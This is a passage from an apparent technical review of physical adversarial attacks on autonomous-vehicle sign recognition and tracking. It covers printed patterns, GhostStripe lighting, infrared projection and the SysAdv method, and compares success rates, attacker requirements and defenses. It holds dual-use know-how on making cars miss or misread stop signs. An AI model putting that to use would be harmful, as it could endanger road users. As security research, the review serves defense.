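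Zhao and colleagues filmed a real stop sign with stickers and a 60 cm poster at distances up to 25 m and angles from 0° to 60°. Averaged over the angles, the hiding attack worked in 89% of frames at 20–25 m but only 70% at 10–15 m. They attribute the drop to the detector recognizing the sign better as it comes closer. The appearing attack, by contrast, was strongest close up. On a cloudy day, it succeeded in over 98% of frames at 5–10 m from every angle. In sunshine, it worked well up to 15 m and then declined quickly, which they attribute to reflections.

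The hiding attack also worked better at wide angles, with 83% success at 60° compared with 60% head-on. A car sees the sign almost head-on for most of its approach, so the head-on figure is more relevant. At 25 mph and 30 frames a second, a car records about 54 frames between 25 m and 5 m from the sign. If the attack succeeds in 60% of them, the detector would still find the stop sign in about 21. That is enough for a rule that accepts a sign after a few detections, but not for one that requires a majority.

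In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test with YOLO v5, using the attack called FTE that Wang and colleagues later printed. They extended EOT with blur, to imitate a shaking camera, and lower resolution, to imitate distance. They filmed more than 1,000 clips with over 100,000 frames, at distances from 30 m down to close range and angles from −60° to 60°, in sun, under cloud and at night.

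All four of their attacks had weak spots:

- Hiding a 40 km/h sign worked best in sunshine. On a cloudy day, success fell to 50% at 25–30 m when the camera was within 30° of head-on.
- A fake 5 km/h sign almost always failed beyond 25 m in daylight. At night it did best at 10–20 m and very poorly within 10 m.
- Making the 40 sign read as any other sign fell below 20% on a cloudy day at 25–30 m and angles of 30–45°.
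- Making the 40 sign read as a 60 worked best at 10–20 m. At night it almost failed within 10 m.

The height of the sign mattered too. Viewed head-on in sunshine from 25–30 m, the 40-to-60 attack succeeded in 3% of frames with the sign at 1.5 m and 57% with the sign at 5.5 m. Within 10 m, raising the sign instead cut success by 45%, perhaps because a high sign looks strongly tilted from close up. But at 27 m, raising the sign by 4 m changes the vertical angle by only about 8°, so the gain at long range probably has more to do with the background or the light.

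Jia and colleagues also filmed from a car moving at 20–30 km/h on a sunny day. Attacks meant to hide the sign succeeded in 96% of 824 frames, those meant to make it read as any other sign in 90% of 525, and those meant to make it read as a 60 in 93% of 645. The fake sign succeeded in 60% of 630 frames. These rates are averages over the whole stretch from 30 m to the sign, so they do not show at what distances the attacks failed.

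The 93% average is also hard to reconcile with the 3% success rate at 25–30 m. If a sixth of the frames had come from that range, the average could not have exceeded 84%. One likely reason is that Jia and colleagues scored misreading attacks only on frames in which the detector read the clean sign correctly. The detector did so much less often beyond 25 m, so the average probably includes few frames from there.

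The attacks' success also depended on the detector. Jia and colleagues tested patterns made for YOLO v5 on four other detectors, head-on over the full 30 m. Patterns meant to hide a sign still worked in 71% to 98% of frames. Patterns meant to make a sign read as a 60 worked in 59% of frames on Faster R-CNN, 46% on SSD, 2% on RetinaNet and 0% on CenterNet. Removing a sign's features seems to carry over to other detectors better than imitating a particular sign. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses can therefore expect the attack to fail in more frames, especially if it aims for a specific misreading.

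### Why success stays uneven

The same print has to work at every distance. Close up, the attacker can use fine detail, but the detector also gets a clear view of the sign's own letters and edges. From far away, the camera captures only the coarse parts of the pattern. This conflict appears in the design by Zhao and colleagues, where the center of the poster has to work alone in near views and as part of a larger pattern in far ones, without the two interfering.

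Jia and colleagues had the same problem in training. When the sign was small in the simulated image, it was hard to find a change that improved the pattern, and training sometimes failed to converge. But leaving out small signs would have weakened the attack at long range. They got the best results when the sign filled 1–10% of the image in one fifth of the training views and 10–50% in the rest. Most of the training views were therefore near ones, which is consistent with the weakness of several of their attacks beyond 20 m.

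A larger or more visible perturbation can survive a wider range of distances and angles, as Athalye and colleagues found, but people are more likely to notice it.

Wang and colleagues found an even larger difference when they printed FTE, which hid a stop sign well at close range but hardly at all at 15–20 m. Their print may not match the original exactly. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, also tried to reproduce FTE and found that the published description lacked key details, including the exact range of transformations.

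If an attack is weak over some range of distances, the car gets a run of correct frames as it drives through that range. At 25 mph, a camera records about 13 frames in 5 m and about 80 in the last 30 m before the sign. If a hiding attack fails throughout one 5 m stretch and works everywhere else, a rule that needs three detections in five frames will find the sign, but a majority vote over all 80 frames will miss it. EOT's average over views is therefore a better guide to beating the majority vote than to beating the three-in-five rule, which depends most on the stretch where the attack is weakest.

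### Printed attacks since late 2025

Two recent attacks show how much a perturbation's survival depends on the kind of pattern. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) confines the perturbation to a thin ring around the edge of the sign, where drivers are less likely to notice it. A neural network generates the ring, and extra terms in the objective keep its color and texture close to those of the sign. The optimization includes EOT with rotations of up to 15° and size changes of up to 10%.

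Ji and colleagues printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 m, 1 m and 1.5 m, at 0° and 15° to either side. They cropped the photos and ran them through a classifier. The attack caused the model it was made for to mislabel 78.3% of the photos, and three other models to mislabel 43% to 52%. The angle made little difference, but the attack succeeded less often at greater distances.

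This test has some of the same limits as the 2017 one, including the paper size and the longest distance. The ring is also unlikely to work at long range because its width is only 4% of the image, or about 3 cm on a sign 76 cm wide. In the earlier pixel example, that would be one or two pixels at 50 m.

DiffSign, a method by Ma and colleagues, creates an appearing attack with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. The attacker describes a sign but replaces its identifying features, for example with a painted ghost in place of the word "STOP". An optimizer then adjusts the inputs to the image generator until YOLO v5 detects a stop sign, while a second term in the objective keeps the picture close to the description. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the generated signs for real ones, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

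Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as 60 cm posters and filmed them at distances up to 30 m. Across two sign types and different distances, angles and light conditions, YOLO v5 reported the fake sign in 83.3% of frames. They also tested other detectors head-on on a sunny day. These are some of the results, as the share of frames in which the detector reported the fake sign:

| Distance | Stop, YOLO v5 | Stop, YOLO v4 | Stop, YOLO v11 | Stop, Faster R-CNN | 5 km/h, YOLO v5 | 5 km/h, Faster R-CNN |
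|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 53% |
| 5–10 m | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 80% | 93% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 99% | 44% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| 20–25 m | 97% | 32% | 41% | 100% | 96% | 85% |
| 25–30 m | 81% | 17% | 62% | 100% | 94% | 70% |

The fake stop sign fooled Faster R-CNN in every frame, although Ma and colleagues had made it for a different model. A vote across these distances would not protect Faster R-CNN. The defense does best with YOLO v4, which mostly failed to detect the poster as a stop sign beyond 15 m. But within 15 m YOLO v4 detected a stop sign in nearly every frame, bringing the total to 64% of frames, so a majority vote over the last 30 m would accept the fake. Giving near frames more weight would help against the printed RP2 stickers but would make this error more likely.

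Lighting affected the fake stop sign much more than the fake 5 km/h speed limit sign. With YOLO v5, the stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night, when it worked least often at long range. The speed limit sign worked in more than 96% of frames in all three conditions.

Ma and colleagues say that nobody yet understands well why pictures from image generators are so robust. In one of their experiments, the attack still worked in 82% of simulated images after they removed the word "STOP" from the description. Removing the sign's shape lowered this to 62%, and removing its color lowered it to 69%. The detectors apparently rely heavily on broad shape and color, which survive at low resolution. Older patterns, which an optimizer builds pixel by pixel, may depend more on details of one model. In simulated images, the poster by Zhao and colleagues fooled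 YOLO v3, its original target, 98.6% of the time and YOLO v5 only 0.5% of the time.

The longer range also changed how a car behaved in a driving simulator. In ten drives with each poster, Ma and colleagues found that the car stopped every time for the DiffSign poster and never for the one by Zhao and colleagues. In outdoor video, YOLO v3 did not recognize that older poster until the camera was about 15 m away, and Ma and colleagues conclude that detection this late leaves too little time to affect the car's decision.

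## Attacks designed to stay stable while the car moves

A vote over labels returns a particular wrong sign only if enough of the wrong labels match. Some attackers therefore aim for the same wrong label throughout the car's approach. The per-frame success rate often doesn't show whether the wrong labels match, because it may count any wrong label as a success.

### Two ways to be wrong over a sequence

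MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, define success for a whole sequence of T frames. The attack succeeds if the classifier misreads at least τ of them:

Σ I[c_t ≠ y] ≥ τ, for t from 1 to T

Here c_t is the label in frame t, y is the correct label, and I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The sequence-level success rate is the share of sequences that pass this test.

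The formula accepts any mixture of wrong labels. A stricter version requires one wrong label k to appear at least τ times:

Σ I[c_t = k] ≥ τ, for t from 1 to T

Suppose the classifier misreads a stop sign in 18 of 30 frames. If all 18 labels are "priority road", that label wins the vote by 18 to 12. If the 18 errors are spread evenly over six labels, each gets three votes, and "stop" wins with 12. Under a rule that requires more than half of the votes, no label wins when the errors are scattered this way, so the attack prevents the car from recognizing the stop sign but cannot make it recognize a different sign instead.

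Scattered labels are also easier to notice. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* calls an attack stable if it produces the same wrong label over enough consecutive frames. If the labels vary, a monitor could detect the malfunction and hand control back to the driver or stop the car safely.

The paper measures stability with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p_k × log₂ p_k

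p_k is the share of frames with label k in a window of 1.5 seconds, a length taken from the traffic-light software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving platform. H is 0 if all labels match and 1 if two labels are equally common. A low value shows only that the labels agree, so a constant wrong label also scores 0.

### GhostStripe and the rolling shutter

Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which records an image row by row. A colored lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice can change while the camera is partway down the image. The camera then records colored stripes across a sign that looks normally lit to a driver.

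In *Invisible Perturbations* (2020), Sayles, Hooda and colleagues used this effect to fool a classifier on single images of indoor objects. In their best example, a coffee mug, the classifier gave the label they wanted in 84% of cases. They could not control when the camera started a frame, so the stripes could appear at any height. They therefore optimized the light for its average effect over all possible offsets, much as EOT averages over viewpoints.

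In a video, however, the pattern on the sign keeps changing, for two reasons:

- The light and the camera run out of step. If the light pattern repeats at a slightly different rate from the camera, the stripes roll up or down the image. The camera used to test GhostStripe reads a new row every 30 microseconds, so a mismatch of 0.3 milliseconds per frame shifts the stripes by ten rows. At 20 m, a 76 cm stop sign is about 150 rows tall in that camera's image, and the stripes would roll across it in half a second.
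- The sign moves and grows in the image as the car approaches. Even if the stripes stay at the same height in the image, they fall on a different part of the sign.

GhostStripe solves the first problem by matching the light to the camera's frame rate, and the second by tracking the car and adjusting the light to the sign's expected position and size in the image. This version, GhostStripe1, keeps the stripes fairly steady on the sign but cannot control where they fall, so the attacker cannot choose which wrong label the sign gets. GhostStripe2 also uses a sensor attached to the victim's camera cable to detect when each frame begins, so the attacker can aim for a particular label.

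The researchers tested both on a real road during a partly cloudy day. They mounted a camera from Baidu Apollo's reference design behind a car's windshield and drove toward a stop sign at about 10 km/h, recording it from 32 m to 10 m away. YOLO located the sign, and a classifier trained on German signs identified it from the cropped images. Without the attack, the classifier made no errors in their tests. The target label for GhostStripe2 was "priority road", which gives the driver right of way.

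The last column below applies a most-frequent-label vote to the average rates, so individual runs could give different results. The figures for the two GhostStripe versions come from attacks in which the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier.

| Light on the sign | Frames misread | Frames with the main or target wrong label | Result of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Stop |
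| Optimized, without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% | Stop |
| GhostStripe2 set for one car position | 48.2% | 35.3% | Stop |
| GhostStripe1 | 81.5% | About 50% | A wrong sign |
| GhostStripe2 | At least 89.5% | 83.2% | Priority road |

The light without timing control follows the 2020 approach and uses the same signal as GhostStripe1, so the difference between those two rows comes from stabilization. Without timing control, the labels had an average entropy of 2.55, about what six equally common labels would give. A vote across frames would usually correct such errors, and a consistency check would probably detect them.

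When the researchers set GhostStripe2 for a single car position, the entropy was only 0.50. The car presumably read the sign correctly over one stretch of road and wrongly over another, with few changes within each window. A check for flickering labels could miss this, although a vote over the whole approach would still give the right answer.

The published success rates of 94% for GhostStripe1 and 97% for GhostStripe2 come from their best runs. Even in its worst run, GhostStripe2 produced "priority road" in 56.6% of frames, enough to win a majority vote over the whole run. GhostStripe1 produced the same wrong label in at least 56.6% of frames in 35% of its runs.

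GhostStripe2 was weakest at long range. The target label appeared in 46.7% of frames when the camera first made out the sign, but in more than 80% within 25 m. A defense that gives near frames more weight would therefore help this attack. The results did not clearly change between 10, 20 and 30 km/h, and nobody tested higher speeds. At 30 km/h, the car covers the 22 m test stretch in 2.6 seconds, or about 79 frames.

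The researchers also built a 1:10 model of a road to vary the light and camera settings. The attack needs a short exposure because a long one blurs the stripes together. At 1/500 of a second, the attack worked well only within the equivalent of 17.5 m, and at 1/250 it never produced the target label. Car cameras generally use short exposures to avoid motion blur. Strong ambient light also weakens the attack, and the researchers suggest that an attacker might have to avoid signs in direct sunlight.

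Some signs are harder to disguise with stripes. With a stationary camera 16 m from a yield sign, the classifier read the sign as "priority road" in 97.3% of frames when the attacker knew its internals, but in only 10.1% when the attacker could see just its outputs. The outdoor tests measured only the classifier's label. The researchers could not test how a car would respond because they knew of no public driving software that reacts to signs it reads on the road.

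The GhostStripe paper discusses several countermeasures:

- A global shutter exposes all rows at once and removes the effect, but it costs more. Randomizing the order of the rows would scatter the stripes.
- Training the classifier on attacked images may make it more resistant, at the cost of extra data collection and possibly worse accuracy on normal signs.
- A second camera with different optics would usually be unaffected, because the attacker tunes the light to one camera. This helps less if the car uses the second camera only as a backup.
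- A detailed map can supply the correct sign, but such maps are expensive and miss temporary changes.

The camera and map options add information that more frames from the same camera cannot provide.

### Shadows fitted to a recorded approach

MohajerAnsari and colleagues attacked whole sequences without using a lamp. Their version of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains 1,306 series of 30 images, and each series shows one sign as a car approaches. They kept 15% of the series, about 196, for testing the attack. Their model classified 97.3% of the clean test images correctly.

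The attack draws a triangular or four-sided shadow on the sign. Inside the shadow, the lightness L of each pixel becomes (1 − α) × L, with α between 0.1 and 0.7. The shadow keeps the same shape and opacity in all 30 images but grows steadily, for example from 60% to 100% of its full size.

A genetic algorithm searches for a shadow that works:

1. It creates a set of random shadows and applies each one to all 30 images.
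2. It scores each shadow by how much it lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label and how much it changes an attention map. The map comes from a second neural network and shows which parts of the sign that network focuses on.
3. It keeps the better half, then combines and slightly alters those shadows to make new ones.
4. It repeats the process until a shadow causes at least τ misreadings or the search reaches its limit.

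The search uses only the classifier's outputs, so the attacker does not need to know its internals. These are the sequence-level success rates for three values of τ:

| Misread frames required, out of 30 | Triangle, without attention score | Triangle, with it | Four-sided, without attention score | Four-sided, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 65.7% | 84.2% | 70.4% | 87.5% |
| 27 | 50.6% | 64.2% | 55.1% | 68.3% |
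| 29 | 40.4% | 52.3% | 45.5% | 56.9% |

The right threshold depends on how the car combines readings across frames. An attack that passes at τ = 17 may leave 13 correct readings, so a car that accepts a sign after three correct readings in five could still report the sign. At τ = 29, at most one correct reading remains, and only a car that accepts a sign on first detection could still report it. With the attention score, the success rate at this threshold was 52% to 57%.

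These rates probably overstate the threat on a road. The algorithm fitted a separate shadow to each series of 30 images, then measured success on those same images. A real attacker has to choose the shadow before the car arrives. The rates also count any wrong label as a success, even if the labels differ from image to image. In one published example, the classifier consistently reads a "go straight" sign as "turn right", but there is no figure for how often the wrong labels agree.

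The growing shadow is also hard to reproduce outdoors. MohajerAnsari and colleagues cropped every image to the sign and resized it, so the sign stays the same size throughout. A fixed shadow on a real sign would also stay the same size in those crops, because the sign and shadow grow together in the camera's view as the car approaches. To match the simulation, the attacker would have to enlarge the shadow on the sign during the few seconds of the approach. The test was entirely digital.

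### Projected and infrared patterns

A projector gives the attacker more control than a sticker does. *SLAP* (2020) projected patterns onto stop signs and noted that an attacker can switch them on and off or change them at will. In principle, the attacker could show one pattern while the car is far away and another when it is close, so no single pattern would have to work at every distance. *CAPAA* (2025) instead looks for one projection that works on several classifiers and remains effective when the camera changes position. A drawback of projecting in visible light is that drivers can see the pattern.

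Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, avoided this by projecting a fixed pattern in infrared light, which people can't see but many cameras can. They drove past signs outdoors, starting 30 m away, and scored all the cropped frames:

| Goal | Success at 10 km/h | Success at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Make a speed limit read as a lower one | 99.4% | 98.0% |
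| Make a speed limit read as a higher one | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Make a stop sign read as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Make a sign read as any other sign | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Hide a sign | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The first three goals each required one chosen wrong label, so at these rates a majority vote would output the attacker's chosen label. The attack reached these rates without tracking the car or synchronizing with its camera. Oddly, the supposedly easier goal of causing any wrong label had a lower rate than the first two. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to slight differences in the driving path and to testing over several hours. At their outdoor location, the sign received about 1,000 lux of ambient light, roughly a hundredth of direct sunlight.

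Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, used a rotating infrared display, mounted in front of the sign, that the attacker can switch on remotely. They filmed the sign from fixed distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20 m, and their results show how a high misreading rate can conceal changing labels. When the display showed a full circle over a stop sign, the classifier ResNet-50 misread every frame, and its most common error at each distance was "no vehicles". With a 30 km/h sign, its most common error was "no vehicles" at 20 m, "no passing" at 15 m and "no vehicles" again at 10 m, while at 5 m it read 97% of frames correctly.

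They then drove toward the 30 km/h sign five times in an indoor parking lot, at no more than 10 km/h. Across seven classifiers, the share of misread frames ranged from 23% to 98%. These figures again count any wrong label, so they don't show which sign a vote would have reported.

The rotating display works only at dusk, at night or in other dim light, because the camera's exposure must be long enough to capture the whole pattern. GhostStripe needs a short exposure, so the same camera setting is unlikely to suit both attacks.

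### Patterns optimized over video

Some newer models take in a whole video clip and give one answer, so the network learns how to combine frames. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, attacked such models with one printed texture, optimized over many clips with different camera and object motion. They found that changes to the texture that strengthened the attack in one clip often weakened it in another. To reduce this conflict, they first pushed the model's internal representations of different clips toward a common region, then optimized the texture to cause wrong answers.

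On clips not used in the optimization, the texture made 41.1% of correct predictions wrong for kitchen activities and 26.0% for a second set of everyday actions. A patch made with EOT, using the same recorded movements, reached 35.7% and 20.2%, while random textures reached 5.4% and 2.3%. Handling many movements together therefore added only five or six percentage points. The tests did not include road signs.

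*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the change in viewpoint instead of resisting it. The researchers optimized camouflage for the side of a vehicle over three consecutive frames. As the viewing angle changes, the detector places the vehicle a little farther to one side each time, and the driving software treats the vehicle as cutting in. In tests on recorded road scenes with simulated camouflage, this caused hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases.

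The result weakens the assumption that a change of view makes errors inconsistent across frames, since an attacker can plan how the errors will change. An attacker has less opportunity to do this with signs than with vehicles, because a car sees a sign almost head-on for most of the approach.

*SwitchPatch* (2025) also presents a fixed printed patch that can produce different effects. The patch switches between them when the lighting changes, when someone places an object such as a traffic cone nearby, or when something covers part of it.

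### What the attacker needs

The sign attacks differ widely in what they demand:

| Attack | Equipment | Tracking the car | Knowledge of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostStripe1 | Lamp and distance sensor at the roadside | Yes | Camera optics, frame rate and exposure; access to the classifier |
| GhostStripe2 | The same, plus a sensor inside the victim's car | Yes | The same |
| Fixed infrared projection | Lamp and printed film, under $50 | No | Camera without an infrared filter; outputs of the classifier or a substitute |
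| Rotating infrared display | Display and battery attached to the sign | No | Camera without an infrared filter; a classifier for choosing the position |
| Temporal shadow | No physical version | Not tested | Outputs of the classifier |

GhostStripe can attack only one car at a time. An attacker can find most of the camera's specifications in data sheets, but getting access to the classifier is harder. GhostStripe2 also requires access to the car, which the GhostStripe paper suggests a dishonest repair shop could provide.

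The fixed infrared projection needs less preparation, and the attacker can develop it on a substitute model. Zimmer and colleagues tested this in simulation, counting any wrong label as a success. Patterns made on a simple classifier worked on more complex ones about 63% of the time, and about 72% of the time in the other direction. Getting an unknown model to give one particular wrong label may be much harder, as Jia and colleagues found with printed patterns.

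A filter that blocks infrared light stops both infrared attacks. When Kühr and colleagues added one to their camera, the two classifiers they tested went from misreading every image to reading them all correctly. But according to Zimmer and colleagues, carmakers often leave such filters out because they add cost and worsen the camera's night vision.

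## Trackers: outlasting them and misleading them

A vote across frames works only if the tracker has linked the right detections to the sign. In most designs, the tracker also determines whether the system treats an object as present. It accepts an object only after several detections and keeps it for a while after the detector loses it. An attacker can try to outlast the tracker by fooling the detector for long enough, or mislead it into linking the wrong detections.

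### How a tracker links detections

Most trackers work by "tracking by detection": a detector finds the objects in each frame separately, and a second program links the results. Adžemović (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, calls this still the dominant approach and traces its modern form to a tracker named SORT. For every new frame, a tracker of this kind goes through five steps:

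1. **Predict.** A Kalman filter estimates where the box of each existing track should now be. In the version described by Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, the filter stores the box's center, size and shape, and how fast its center and size are changing. It assumes that these speeds stay the same until the next frame.
2. **Compare.** The tracker measures how well each predicted box overlaps each detected one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch.
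3. **Match.** The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the set of pairs with the best total overlap. The tracker rejects pairs that overlap too little.
4. **Correct.** The filter moves each prediction part of the way toward its matched detection: new position = predicted position + K × (detected position − predicted position). K lies between 0 and 1, and is higher if the settings treat detections as reliable. The filter adjusts the speeds in a similar way.
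5. **Create and delete.** The tracker accepts a new object after H consecutive detections (the hit count) and deletes a track after R consecutive misses (the reserved age).

Some trackers also compare what the objects look like, which helps when two of them are close together.

Signs are fairly easy to track. A roadside sign grows and drifts outward in the image as the car approaches. With the camera from the earlier examples and a speed of 25 mph, a sign 3 m to the side moves about 8 pixels between frames when it is 20 m away and 100 pixels wide. At 10 m, it moves about 31 pixels and is 200 pixels wide. Boxes from neighboring frames therefore overlap well even if the tracker predicts the sign's motion poorly.

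### Hit count and reserved age

A common recommendation, from *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks* (2019), is to set H to 0.2 times the frame rate and R to twice the frame rate, or 6 and 60 at 30 frames per second. These values scored best on the training videos of MOT16, a benchmark for tracking pedestrians, so they may not be right for signs. Other trackers use very different settings. For example, SORT deletes a track after a single missed frame, according to *Comparative study of multi-person tracking methods* (2023).

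At 25 mph, a car travels 2.2 m in six frames and 22 m in 60. Once the tracker has accepted a sign, a hiding attack must succeed in every frame for 22 m, because a single detection resets the count of misses. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019; a different team from the one behind FTE) concluded that an attack on the detector needs a per-frame success rate above 98%, which no published attack had reached. Even at 98%, if frames are independent, an attack has only about a 30% chance (0.98^60) of getting through 60 frames. A 90% chance would require a per-frame rate of 99.8%.

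This argument applies to a sign that the car is already tracking. A sticker is normally in place before the car arrives, and the attacker can then try to keep the tracker from ever accepting the sign. That only requires breaking up every run of six detections, which is much easier. The table gives the chances over a stretch of 60 frames, with H = 6, R = 60, independent frames and a detector that makes no other errors:

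| Per-frame success rate | Untracked sign stays hidden | Tracked sign gets deleted | Fake sign gets accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | Almost 0 | 37% |
| 70% | 97% | Almost 0 | 93% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 0.2% | Almost 100% |
| 98% | Almost 100% | 30% | Almost 100% |

An attack that works in 70% of frames has practically no chance of removing an existing track, but it usually prevents a new one from forming. The same rate is enough to get a fake sign accepted, and the tracker then keeps it through as many as 59 misses in a row.

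Real attacks do not fail at random moments, which helps the defender against hiding attacks. If an attack fails over one 5 m stretch at 25 mph, the tracker gets more than the six detections it needs and then keeps tracking the sign for at least the next 22 m. Where the attack fails therefore matters more than its average success rate.

### A driving simulation with printed stop signs

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used a simulator to test whether hiding a stop sign from the detector also makes a car drive past it. Its lead author also led the 2024 study of production cars.

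They printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three published attacks: RP2, FTE and SIB (the hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues). They filmed each sign from 45 m down to 4 m along the path a car would take, and measured how often the detector missed it in each 5 m stretch. They then drove a simulated car toward a stop sign and randomly dropped detections at the same rates, so if an attack had worked in 60% of frames at some distance, 60% of the detections there were removed. The remaining detections went to a tracker with a Kalman filter, a route planner from Baidu Apollo, and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

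None of the attacks made the car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs per setting. The tracker always accepted the sign while the car still had room to stop. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 m to stop at the line, and YOLO v3 still detected the SIB sign in 90% of frames at 15–20 m.

The attacks had looked much stronger when judged by single frames, partly because the detectors also missed clean signs at long range. The measured detection rates give these averages over all distances:

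| Attack and detector | Frames missed, clean sign | Frames missed, altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 66% | 71% |
| SIB, YOLO v3 | 44% | 53% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 44% | 53% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 26% | 41% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 0% | 5% |

RP2 had the highest success rate, 71%, but YOLO v2 detected neither altered nor clean signs beyond 20 m. Between 10 and 20 m, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The null result is weaker evidence for trackers than it appears, because some of the attacks barely affected the detector at the distances that mattered.

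Dropping detections at random also treats frames as independent, but real misses and detections tend to come in runs. Longer runs of misses make it easier to delete a track, while longer runs of detections make it easier to create one, so it is unclear whether the simplification favors the attacker or the defender.

### Fitting an attack to the braking point

Wang and colleagues found two weaknesses in how earlier attackers had optimized their patterns, and corrected both in a method called SysAdv.

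The first concerns the size of the sign in the training images. Attackers who use EOT usually choose sizes uniformly, so a sign 150 pixels wide is as common as one 50 pixels wide. A camera in a moving car records many more small signs than large ones. If the sign has width L and stands at distance D, and the camera has focal length f, the apparent size is

s = f × L / D

Suppose the car starts at distance D₀ and moves at a constant speed v, while the camera takes η frames per second. By the time the sign has grown to size s, the number of frames recorded is

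F = (D₀ − D) × η / v = (D₀ − f × L / s) × η / v

The derivative of F with respect to s gives the number of frames per unit of apparent size:

dF/ds = η × f × L / (v × s²)

Speed and frame rate affect the number of frames but not how they are distributed across sign sizes. The probability of a size s is proportional to 1/s², which gives every meter of road the same weight. In the earlier example, the sign is 40 pixels wide at 50 m, 100 at 20 m and 200 at 10 m. Between 50 m and 10 m, three quarters of the frames show a sign of 100 pixels or less, but sampling sizes uniformly would put only three eighths of the training images in that range.

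The second weakness is that earlier attackers chose the range of distances without considering when the car has to brake. Detections no longer matter once the car is too close to stop, and the attack isn't needed when the car is too far away for the detector to find even a clean sign. SysAdv therefore optimizes the pattern only for the distances in between.

An attack is easier to optimize for a narrower range of sign sizes. In a fully simulated test of the RP2 attack, Wang and colleagues trained one pattern on signs 30 to 100 pixels wide and another on signs 30 to 416 pixels wide. At 15–20 m, the first pattern hid the sign in 81% of frames and the second in 1%. At 4–5 m, the first hid it in 7% and the second in 99%, but a car at normal speed can no longer stop in that distance.

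They then printed new signs and repeated the driving test. These are the shares of runs in which the car passed the stop line:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Size correction only | Range correction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
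| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The comparison covers only speeds at which the car always stopped for a clean sign. This excludes YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph.

Driving slowly protects the car because it can brake later, so the attack has to work at closer range, where it is usually weakest. At 25 mph, the FTE pattern for YOLO v5 needed an extra smoothing term in its optimization, which raised its success at 10–15 m from 4% to 42% but cut it at 20–25 m from 93% to 24%. The car still stopped in nine runs out of ten.

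The hit count probably explains why moderate per-frame rates led to so many violations. At 30 mph, YOLO v5 missed the FTE sign optimized with both corrections in almost every frame beyond 20 m, but in only 47% of frames at 15–20 m. If the software handles 20 frames a second and H is 4, the tracker gets about seven frames at 15–20 m. It would get four detections in a row in about 20% of runs, so the car would miss the sign in about 80%, as in the simulation. The match is looser in some other rows, but the calculation shows how much a strict rule for new objects can help a hiding attack.

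Wang and colleagues also varied the tracker settings and the braking strength for YOLO v5 at 35 mph:

| H, R | Source of the setting | Original FTE, gentle braking | Original FTE, hard braking | SysAdv, gentle braking | SysAdv, hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 | Baidu Apollo | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3, 5 | Autoware.AI | 50% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 4, 40 | Research tracker | 40% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

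Gentle braking is 3.4 m/s² and hard braking is 6 m/s². Raising the reserved age R from 5 or 6 to 40 gave no visible protection against SysAdv. That makes sense if the tracker never accepted the sign in time, because a longer reserved age only preserves tracks the tracker has already created.

The violations with the original FTE pattern are harder to interpret. Gentle braking from 35 mph takes about 36 m, and YOLO v5 detected even a clean sign in only 25% of frames at 35–40 m. The detector's short range may therefore have caused some of these violations, but the comparison has no clean-sign runs to test this.

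SysAdv assumes full knowledge of the detector, and nobody drove a real car in these tests. It still makes the original null result much less reassuring, since those attacks failed partly because their designers had optimized them for the wrong stretch of road.

### How long a pattern has to last in other driving tests

Another simulation produced violations even with older patterns. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a car approached altered stop signs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The detector responded late, so the car braked late and passed the sign. The margin was already small, because the detection rate for a clean sign was only 75%.

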